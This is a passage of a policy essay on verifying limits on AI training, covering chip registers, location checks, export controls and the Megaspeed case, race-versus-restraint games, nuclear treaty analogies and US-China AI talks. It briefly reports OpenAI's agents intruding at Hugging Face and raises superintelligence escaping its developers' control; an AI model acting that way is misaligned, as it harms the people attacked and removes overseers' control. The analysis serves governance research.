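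Small errors in a chip register would also matter. If a country had a million chips and its register was off by 1 per cent, inspectors would be unable to account for 10,000 chips. Those would be enough for three simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁵ operations each, but a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need three times as many.

A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs the reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

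greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Someone who extracted the secret key could fake the reply from another machine, so the method depends on secure hardware.

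Checking what the chips have computed is harder. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the chip's work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips save occasional fingerprints of the weights during training. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, and inspectors repeat short stretches of it to check whether the fingerprints match.

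Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If they choose chips at random, the chance of finding at least one from a secret run is about

1 − (1 − share of chips in the secret run)^(number of chips checked)

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, 3,200 of which were used in a secret training run. Checking 100 chips at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that a check always identifies a chip that was used in the run, and that every chip is on the register. Inspectors can't select a chip they don't know about, just as nuclear inspectors in Iraq couldn't check facilities they didn't know about.

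Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest building restrictions into AI chips. One version would stop a chip after a set number of operations. Another would require the owner to renew a licence, and a third would let chips connect only to a fixed group of others, which would prevent anyone from assembling a huge cluster. They accept that some of their proposals, especially those that change the hardware, are not ready for use.

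| Method | What it could show or prevent | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Visits to count chips | Whether declared chips are present | In use for some export checks, not as a regular international system |
| Location checks by reply time | Roughly where a chip is | Early use |
| Worldwide chip register | Who should have each chip | Design, though makers already keep serial numbers and sales records |
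| Puzzles for random chips | Whether a chip is busy with undeclared work | Design |
| Replaying parts of a training run | Whether the declared run really happened | Prototypes on small models |
| Limits built into chips | Runs above the limit | Mostly designs |

Governments could start counting chips fairly soon, but methods for checking the computation itself need further research first. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on registers, visits and company records.

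### Weak points and proposed remedies

Chips leave no radioactive traces, so inspectors who search an empty hall can't tell whether it held a training cluster last month. The main remedy is to track chips from the factory, but that works poorly for the millions of chips that companies sold before any register existed. This problem would shrink over time, because many of today's chips will have failed or fallen far behind newer ones within about five years, while plutonium stays usable for decades.

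A country or company could evade the limit by stealing the weights of a finished model instead of training its own. Chip inspectors would find nothing wrong, because the training took place elsewhere or was legal at the time. The proposed remedy is better security at the companies that hold the weights. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no AI company had reached level three in 2024. The companies therefore could not expect to stop criminal gangs or insiders, let alone foreign intelligence services.

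Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each could do the work of one with 32,000, and each would draw only three megawatts. Distance used to make this impractical, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the weights. A full set of updates for a model with 500 billion weights is about one terabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send over a fast link of 100 gigabits a second. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only every few hundred steps. Inspectors could respond by counting all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are. They would need cooperation from every country with a site, and a reporting rule that covers sites much smaller than today's frontier data centres.

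A limit on the initial training run would not cover the capability added later by reinforcement learning or by letting a finished model work on each question for longer. Both use the same chips that answer customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which looks very like serving customers to an observer outside the building. A treaty could count every operation used to improve a model, at whatever stage, but inspectors would then need records of ordinary use as well as of training. Alternatively, it could limit the total number of chips each side has. That would be simpler to check, but it would be much harder to get companies to accept because it would restrict harmless work too.

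As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective and inspectors have to detect smaller groups of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a developer reaches a known level of performance with less compute. The panel would learn of such gains only from developers who disclose them, and a country that was secretly training models would have a strong reason not to. Repeated cuts would also bring the threshold closer to the small training runs that are easiest to hide. A limit on the largest runs could be verified for some years, but probably not indefinitely.

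### Export controls on chips

Nuclear suppliers began to coordinate their exports after India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group now generally sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept IAEA safeguards, including inspections, on all their nuclear material. India has been an exception since 2008.

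American controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022, work mostly by blocking sales. They are meant to keep the most advanced chips from China and some other countries, and they offer no inspection scheme through which a Chinese company could qualify to buy them. The US government also largely sets the controls alone and can change them. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent fee, according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*.

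Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If each chip ran at the speed assumed above, together they could carry out 27 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

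Known smuggling cases are smaller. One operation, reported in a PC Gamer headline, was worth $160 million. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would buy 4,000 to 5,300 chips, enough for a 90-day training run of 10²⁵ operations but not one of 10²⁶. Prosecutors described methods that nuclear inspectors would recognise. The smugglers allegedly bought through intermediaries, named false customers, relabelled the chips with an invented company's name and described them in the paperwork as generic computer parts.

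Chinese developers have also been able to use restricted chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. Nuclear suppliers never faced this problem, because uranium cannot be enriched over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address remote access. At the start of December members of Congress from both parties were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Any limit on remote access requires cloud companies to find out who their customers really are, and customers can easily hide their identity behind a chain of subsidiaries.

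### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the best public test so far of whether governments can track chips after a sale. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore officials inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

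The more serious claims come from the press. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* cites a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips and made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. That sum would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips, more than enough for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites another Times claim that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision.

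On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to buy American technology and will usually not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting chips (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026), but it did not state that they had diverted any.

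| Claim | Who makes it | Position at the start of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Megaspeed may have broken export law | Commerce and Justice departments | Under criminal investigation; no charges announced |
| It passed chips, or their use, to Chinese companies | New York Times | Unproven; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Speedmatrix received chips after the "no sell" decision | New York Times | Nvidia argues that it had Commerce's permission for shipments |
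| Seven companies pose a significant risk of diversion | Commerce Department | Grounds for a trade restriction; Alibaba calls the listing of its subsidiary a mistake |
| There is no evidence of diversion | Nvidia, after an internal review in 2025 | The seller's own conclusion, not an independent finding |

After two years, a site visit and a request for the seller's records, the American government had not publicly established where all of Megaspeed's chips were or who had used them. The public evidence doesn't show that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and investigators may know more than they can disclose before a trial. But a treaty partner would need an answer within weeks or months, because a forbidden training run could be over in 90 days.

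At least three things may have happened to the chips. They may still be in Southeast Asia, rented to customers who were entitled to use them. They may be there but rented to Chinese developers who use them remotely. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer, and such rentals could have been lawful before the November rule. The third possibility is that someone shipped the chips to China. A location check would reveal the shipment, but only customer records could distinguish the two kinds of rental.

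A single visit can't show that chips stayed in place either, since chips present in June 2025 could have been moved in July. Nuclear inspectors would have sealed the racks or left a camera. In November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, which is a first step toward similar continuous monitoring. A smuggler could avoid the location check by taking a chip offline, but inspectors would then know which chips to ask about.

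## Rivalry between states and the case for an international agreement

A government that can't tell where another country's chips are has reason to fear that the other country will keep training while its own companies hold back. Opponents of a pause build an argument on that fear:

1. Rival states will continue, whatever one government does.
2. The state that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
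3. So a state that restrains itself alone only hands over the lead.

In September, President Trump played down calls to slow AI development by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Dario Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. In his essay calling for pacing, he warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger and asked for continued limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But he concluded that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation.

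### Would rivals continue?

Chinese developers would almost certainly keep working if only American companies stopped. Their pace is less certain, because they get part of their computing power from abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If American officials closed both routes, China would lose almost 40 per cent of that compute. If that compute were growing fourfold a year, the loss would set its developers back a little over four months.

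China's own chipmakers could fill some of the gap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he was defending American chip policy at the time.

Chinese developers may also depend on American models. In September three US security agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, slowing American companies would also slow the developers who copy them, because they need a better model to copy. It would also slow anyone who steals American models' weights.

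If American companies are eight months ahead and pause training for six months, a rival that keeps its full speed cuts the lead to two months. A rival that slows to half speed without new American models to copy cuts it to five. A rival that can only copy might catch up with the last American model but could not pass it. Nobody knows which case is most realistic. If the aim is only to hinder copying, delaying releases would work better than halting training, because American companies could keep improving models that outsiders can't query.

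A unilateral pause can do harm even if no rival overtakes the state that pauses. One study in Hatz's review models a technology race and finds that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A pause that shrinks a comfortable lead to a narrow one could make competitors more reckless in the race that follows.

### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That four-year lead didn't stop the Soviet programme or make Stalin accept American terms for international control.

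Superintelligence could differ from nuclear weapons because AI systems already help to build their successors, so a small lead might grow. METR's findings at Anthropic support the idea that AI speeds up AI research, but they don't show that the resulting lead would let one state dominate another. Dominance would also depend on factories, armies and how quickly rivals learned the same methods.

The premise also requires that an AI powerful enough to settle the contest between states still obey the winner. If a superintelligent system stops obeying its developers, the state that built it first has gained nothing. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

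### Two small games

The disagreement is easier to see in a game where two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the state choosing, and the same numbers apply when its rival chooses.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | 3 | 1 |
| Racing | 4 | 2 |

If the other side holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other side races, the state gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side does better by breaking the promise.

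A treaty with inspections can change these payoffs. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and the penalty is F, racing against a restrained rival has an average payoff of 4 − dF, which is worse than restraint when dF is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 2 to make racing the worse choice.

Danger can change the numbers too. Suppose that a state which races alone may lose control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5. Let p be the chance that the other side restrains itself. Then

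average result of restraint = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

average result of racing = 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Restraint is better when 1 + 2p > 2 + 0.5p, which means p is greater than two thirds. This second game has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race, because each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

The required level of trust depends on the danger. If racing alone is worth x, and everything else stays the same, restraint is better when

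p > 1 ÷ (4 − x)

| Value of racing alone | Chance of the other side's restraint that makes restraint worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |
| 2.9 | More than 91 per cent |
| 2.5 | More than 67 per cent |
| 2 | More than 50 per cent |
| 1 | More than 33 per cent |

Two advisers can therefore use the same reasoning and recommend opposite policies. One might set x at 4 because they think the winner will get a valuable and controllable technology, while the other sets it at 2.5 or less because they think the winner will run a serious risk of disaster. They may also disagree about whether China or the United States would keep its word.

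Both governments need to see the danger for restraint to hold. If Washington sees it and Beijing does not, Beijing will race, and Washington, knowing this, will race as well. A catastrophe abroad would also hurt a country that had held back, so the danger relevant to each state's decision is only what its own racing would add. The case for holding back alone is therefore weaker than the total risk of catastrophe suggests.

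Governments decide repeatedly whether to cooperate, so they can take small steps, such as pausing briefly, sharing test results or accepting partial limits, and see whether the other side does the same. This approach fails if one state believes that a single breakthrough would end the contest, because it would not expect to be punished later for cheating.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States made the most ambitious attempt so far to escape such a race. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, published its report in March. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, developed many of its ideas. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, since the same plants could serve reactors and bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium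 mines and carry out all the dangerous work, leaving states with safer activities such as research. If a state seized a plant or opened its own mine, everyone else would have a clear warning.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would hand over its bombs and secrets in stages as the controls took effect. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then agree on controls. In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never put into effect.

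The studies that Hatz reviews attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. In one of them, Boudreaux concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. It had grounds for thinking so, because the plan required it to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union's own terms would have made the United States give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

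Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, and he may never have meant to accept any plan, so better terms might not have won his agreement. Still, Boudreaux reasonably draws the lesson that rivals won't regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Another team in the review, led by Emery-Xu, wants to revive the idea of international control, but concedes that it has no modern precedent and would require states to give up much of their sovereignty.

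### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next proposal, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" of December 1953, was much less ambitious. The nuclear powers would contribute fissile material to an international agency for peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, but its fuel bank achieved little at first. It inspected only what states agreed to place under inspection, often imported reactors and fuel.

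The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, extended those inspections through a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised help with it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but those that joined had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member may leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

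Almost every country belongs to the treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They have found it harder to agree on whether the nuclear powers are keeping their side of the bargain, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without a joint final document. Another was due to be held in New York in April and May 2026, but a review conference can't amend the treaty, so the unequal terms of 1968 still apply. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

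The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model for stopping AI from spreading than for pausing frontier research. It did little to restrain the leading nuclear powers, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, long after the treaty took effect. A limit on American and Chinese training runs would be more like the separate arms talks between Washington and Moscow, which produced their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other, and neither had to accept permanent inferiority.

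### What the AI proposals ask of states

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence projects above a certain level of capability or compute. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) borrows from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", and Belfield proposes combining four institutions, two of them modelled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states rely on the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Later that year the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building it too soon.

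| Proposal | What leading AI states would accept | What other states would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment for the largest projects | The same, if they have such projects |
| Belfield | Rules for their own developers, checked by an international agency | The same rules, in exchange for advanced chips |
| Chips for Peace | Domestic rules, sharing of benefits and a common policy on chip exports | Domestic rules, in exchange for benefits and chips |
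| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | The risk that rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence | Measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A halt to large training runs and to some research | The same |

OpenAI's proposal leaves open what happens when a powerful state refuses an inspection. The IAEA can only refer a case to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency built the same way could not force either country to comply. Baruch tried to solve this problem by removing the veto. The agency could still tell each country what the other was doing, which might be enough to raise p in the second game.

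The agency Belfield proposes would grow out of the existing network of government AI testing institutes. The institutes would first run joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards at international summits, and only later test inspections of data centres. His "Secure Chips Agreement" would put pressure on countries to regulate by tying chip sales to regulation. He also wants the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training together in one project, which would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. China could easily see that sequence as another Baruch Plan.

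Chips for Peace has a similar weakness. Emery-Xu's team warns that a club of advanced states can deepen global inequality, and many countries make the same complaint about the nuclear treaty. Both schemes also assume that access to chips is a strong enough reward. That may be true for smaller countries, but China is developing its own supply, and has more reason to do so each time the United States withholds chips to apply pressure. If the Institute for Progress's estimates are about right, American leverage is considerable for the next year or two and will probably shrink after that.

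States would not need a treaty to deter one another by threatening sabotage. They would start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects that states may not be able to observe one another's progress well enough. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the suggested trigger, AI that improves itself, is too vague and comes too late.

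If a rival has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 60 per cent chance of then stopping it, the project still succeeds 64 per cent of the time. A state might also strike a harmless project by mistake. It would have to attack first, on the basis of an intelligence estimate, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates against an attack that everyone can see. The bombing of Iran in 2025 is a closer precedent, and it left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium than before. Another work in Hatz's review uses deterrence for the opposite purpose, suggesting that threats of retaliation could protect AI infrastructure and let rival powers coexist.

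MIRI's draft is the most demanding proposal. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bills, and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, whereas the nuclear treaties never banned research on fission. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is low enough to catch most evasion, but it would also affect many universities and ordinary companies. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

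### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had held a first session by 24 September. American and Chinese officials had also met once in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.

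The United States and China announced a new arrangement on AI during Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage limits what anyone may train. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, while the Chinese one keeps "AI".

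The incident channel could still help. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But officials can pass on only what they know, and OpenAI did not identify its agents as the intruders at Hugging Face until about a week after the attack.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nuclear history suggests that simple methods will be easier to share. One study in Hatz's review finds that when the United States cooperated with Russia and China on nuclear safety, complex technologies needed close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. A test of whether a model can design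 cyberweapons may likewise reveal how to build them, whereas a list of good testing practices reveals little.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said that they would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ reports that he did not say what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so he may have in mind a deal between the two governments with no international agency. Still, his remark about the danger is a change from "whoever wins AI, wins". In terms of the games, he seems to have lowered his estimate of x by an unknown amount.

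Bessent reported one specific understanding, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. This extends a position from 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the new understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would not slow AI training.

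Chinese officials have spoken often about AI risk but avoided the question of a slowdown. On 14 September, when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Two weeks later Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

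Foreign minister Wang Yi went a little further on 23 October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes his call to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" and his wish to keep AI under human control. Xi repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These statements are compatible with a limit on training but don't commit China to one. They also don't support the common assumption among American opponents of a pause that China would refuse any limit.

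Chips are the most immediate obstacle. The day after Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips in November, Guo called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", Global Times reports in *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York institute, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute. Much as in the 1946 negotiations, the leading country wants to keep its advantage until it can trust the controls, while the country behind has little reason to accept controls that preserve that advantage. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

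## Government ownership and secrecy

On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. It gave the American government much the same control over atomic energy at home that Baruch wanted an international authority to have worldwide. Some politicians and researchers now want a state-led AI project, usually because they see AI as a strategic technology, one that a state treats as decisive for its security. However, a government can treat a technology as strategic without owning it.

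| Relationship | What the government does | Nuclear example | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Holds title to the material, plants or product | Uranium enrichment plants after 1946 | A national laboratory trains its own frontier model |
| Direction | Orders a private owner to supply something | Wartime priority for the Manhattan Project's orders | An order to supply a model on the government's terms |
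| Purchase | Negotiates a contract | Navy reactors from Westinghouse | The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies |
| Regulation | Sets rules for everyone in the field | Reactor licences | A law with a compute threshold |

These relationships differ in what a company can refuse. A state laboratory has no outside owner to object. A company under government direction has to obey, a supplier can turn down the contract, and a regulated company can escape most of the rules only by giving up the regulated activity.

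### The Atomic Energy Acts

The 1946 Act gave the new Atomic Energy Commission "all right, title, and interest" in fissile material, including any produced later, and promised to compensate existing owners. It also made the Commission the "exclusive owner" of the plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A compute threshold would similarly leave small training runs in private hands.

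The rules on information were stricter still. "Restricted data" meant "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate power. Everything in those fields was secret unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because a physicist's new calculation counts as restricted data before any official has seen it. Other military information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

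By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, but they could not design reactors without secret data. The new Act let cleared companies see the data they needed and told the Commission to release whatever it could without "undue risk to the common defense and security". Companies could own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until a 1964 law allowed private ownership, and it has kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

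### Secrecy in court

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained restricted data no matter where Morland had got it.

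American courts rarely forbid publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in *United States v. Progressive* Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction stopping a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would restrict its freedom of speech, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

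Six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" information can include a private citizen's own work, so the main precedent is one district judge's temporary order.

Later cases dealt with computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech when cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. They stressed that they were not calling all software speech. They also held that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion.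 The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before that panel could decide it.

Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). A third court agreed in 2001 that code is speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas in it.

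| What a law might forbid | Closest precedent | What remains unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a paper on AI methods | *Progressive* and the Pentagon Papers | Whether the harm is direct and serious enough |
| Publishing training code | *Bernstein*, *Junger* and the DVD case | How much the code's function counts against its author |
| Publishing weights | None that fits closely | Whether weights are speech at all |
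| Leaving secret weights unprotected | Ordinary security rules | Little, since the company is not trying to publish |

A ban on publishing AI papers would be the hardest control to defend. Someone who reads a paper on efficient training still needs thousands of chips to do any harm, and may well do something useful with it. Most nuclear experts in 1946 had worked on a secret government project, whereas AI researchers in many countries have published their main methods for years. A US "born secret" rule, which classifies information from the moment it is created, would apply even to a student's notes, but people in Paris or Beijing could still publish the same idea.

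Weights are different because nobody can read 500 billion numbers as an argument, and whoever downloads them has a working system. A court might therefore follow the DVD case and ask whether a ban on publishing them serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Defenders of open weights can reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify the model, much as Bernstein wanted for his program. No American appeals court appears to have decided the question. A ban limited to models that showed a specific dangerous ability in tests would probably stand a better chance in court than a ban on all open weights.

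Officials have so far mostly avoided the problem. In January 2025, President Biden's administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights. President Trump's administration abandoned the rule that May. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the later controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so those controls didn't test whether developers have a right to publish theirs.

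### Proposals for a state-led project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. It asked for multiyear government contracts for AI and data centre companies and the top military priority rating for their supplies. Under these measures the government would buy from and direct private companies, but the commission did not ask it to take over any of them.

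The Energy Department's programme is even further from its "Manhattan Project 2" slogan. President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 told the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that scientists could train AI for research. It aimed to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It had also offered federal land for private data centres, including at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium.

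Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips, so the government may soon own enough hardware to train a large model itself. But the government's announced plans were to do scientific work and leave general frontier models to AI companies.

Researchers have proposed several arrangements between government contracts and full government ownership. Alex Pascal and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt University argued in 2024 for "public AI", in which the government would own computing facilities and employ its own developers while regulating private companies. The same year, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described "soft nationalization", in which the government would gradually take control of security, staffing or deployment decisions while shareholders kept their shares. Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, compared a single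 combined Western project with several competing ones and opposed the single project, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Buying the companies outright would be extremely expensive. In 1946 the government mostly took legal title to plants it had already spent around $2 billion on. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for private property it takes, and a CNBC interviewer put Anthropic's value at its November 2026 stock market debut at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is about twice annual US defence spending, and Anthropic is one of several leading developers.

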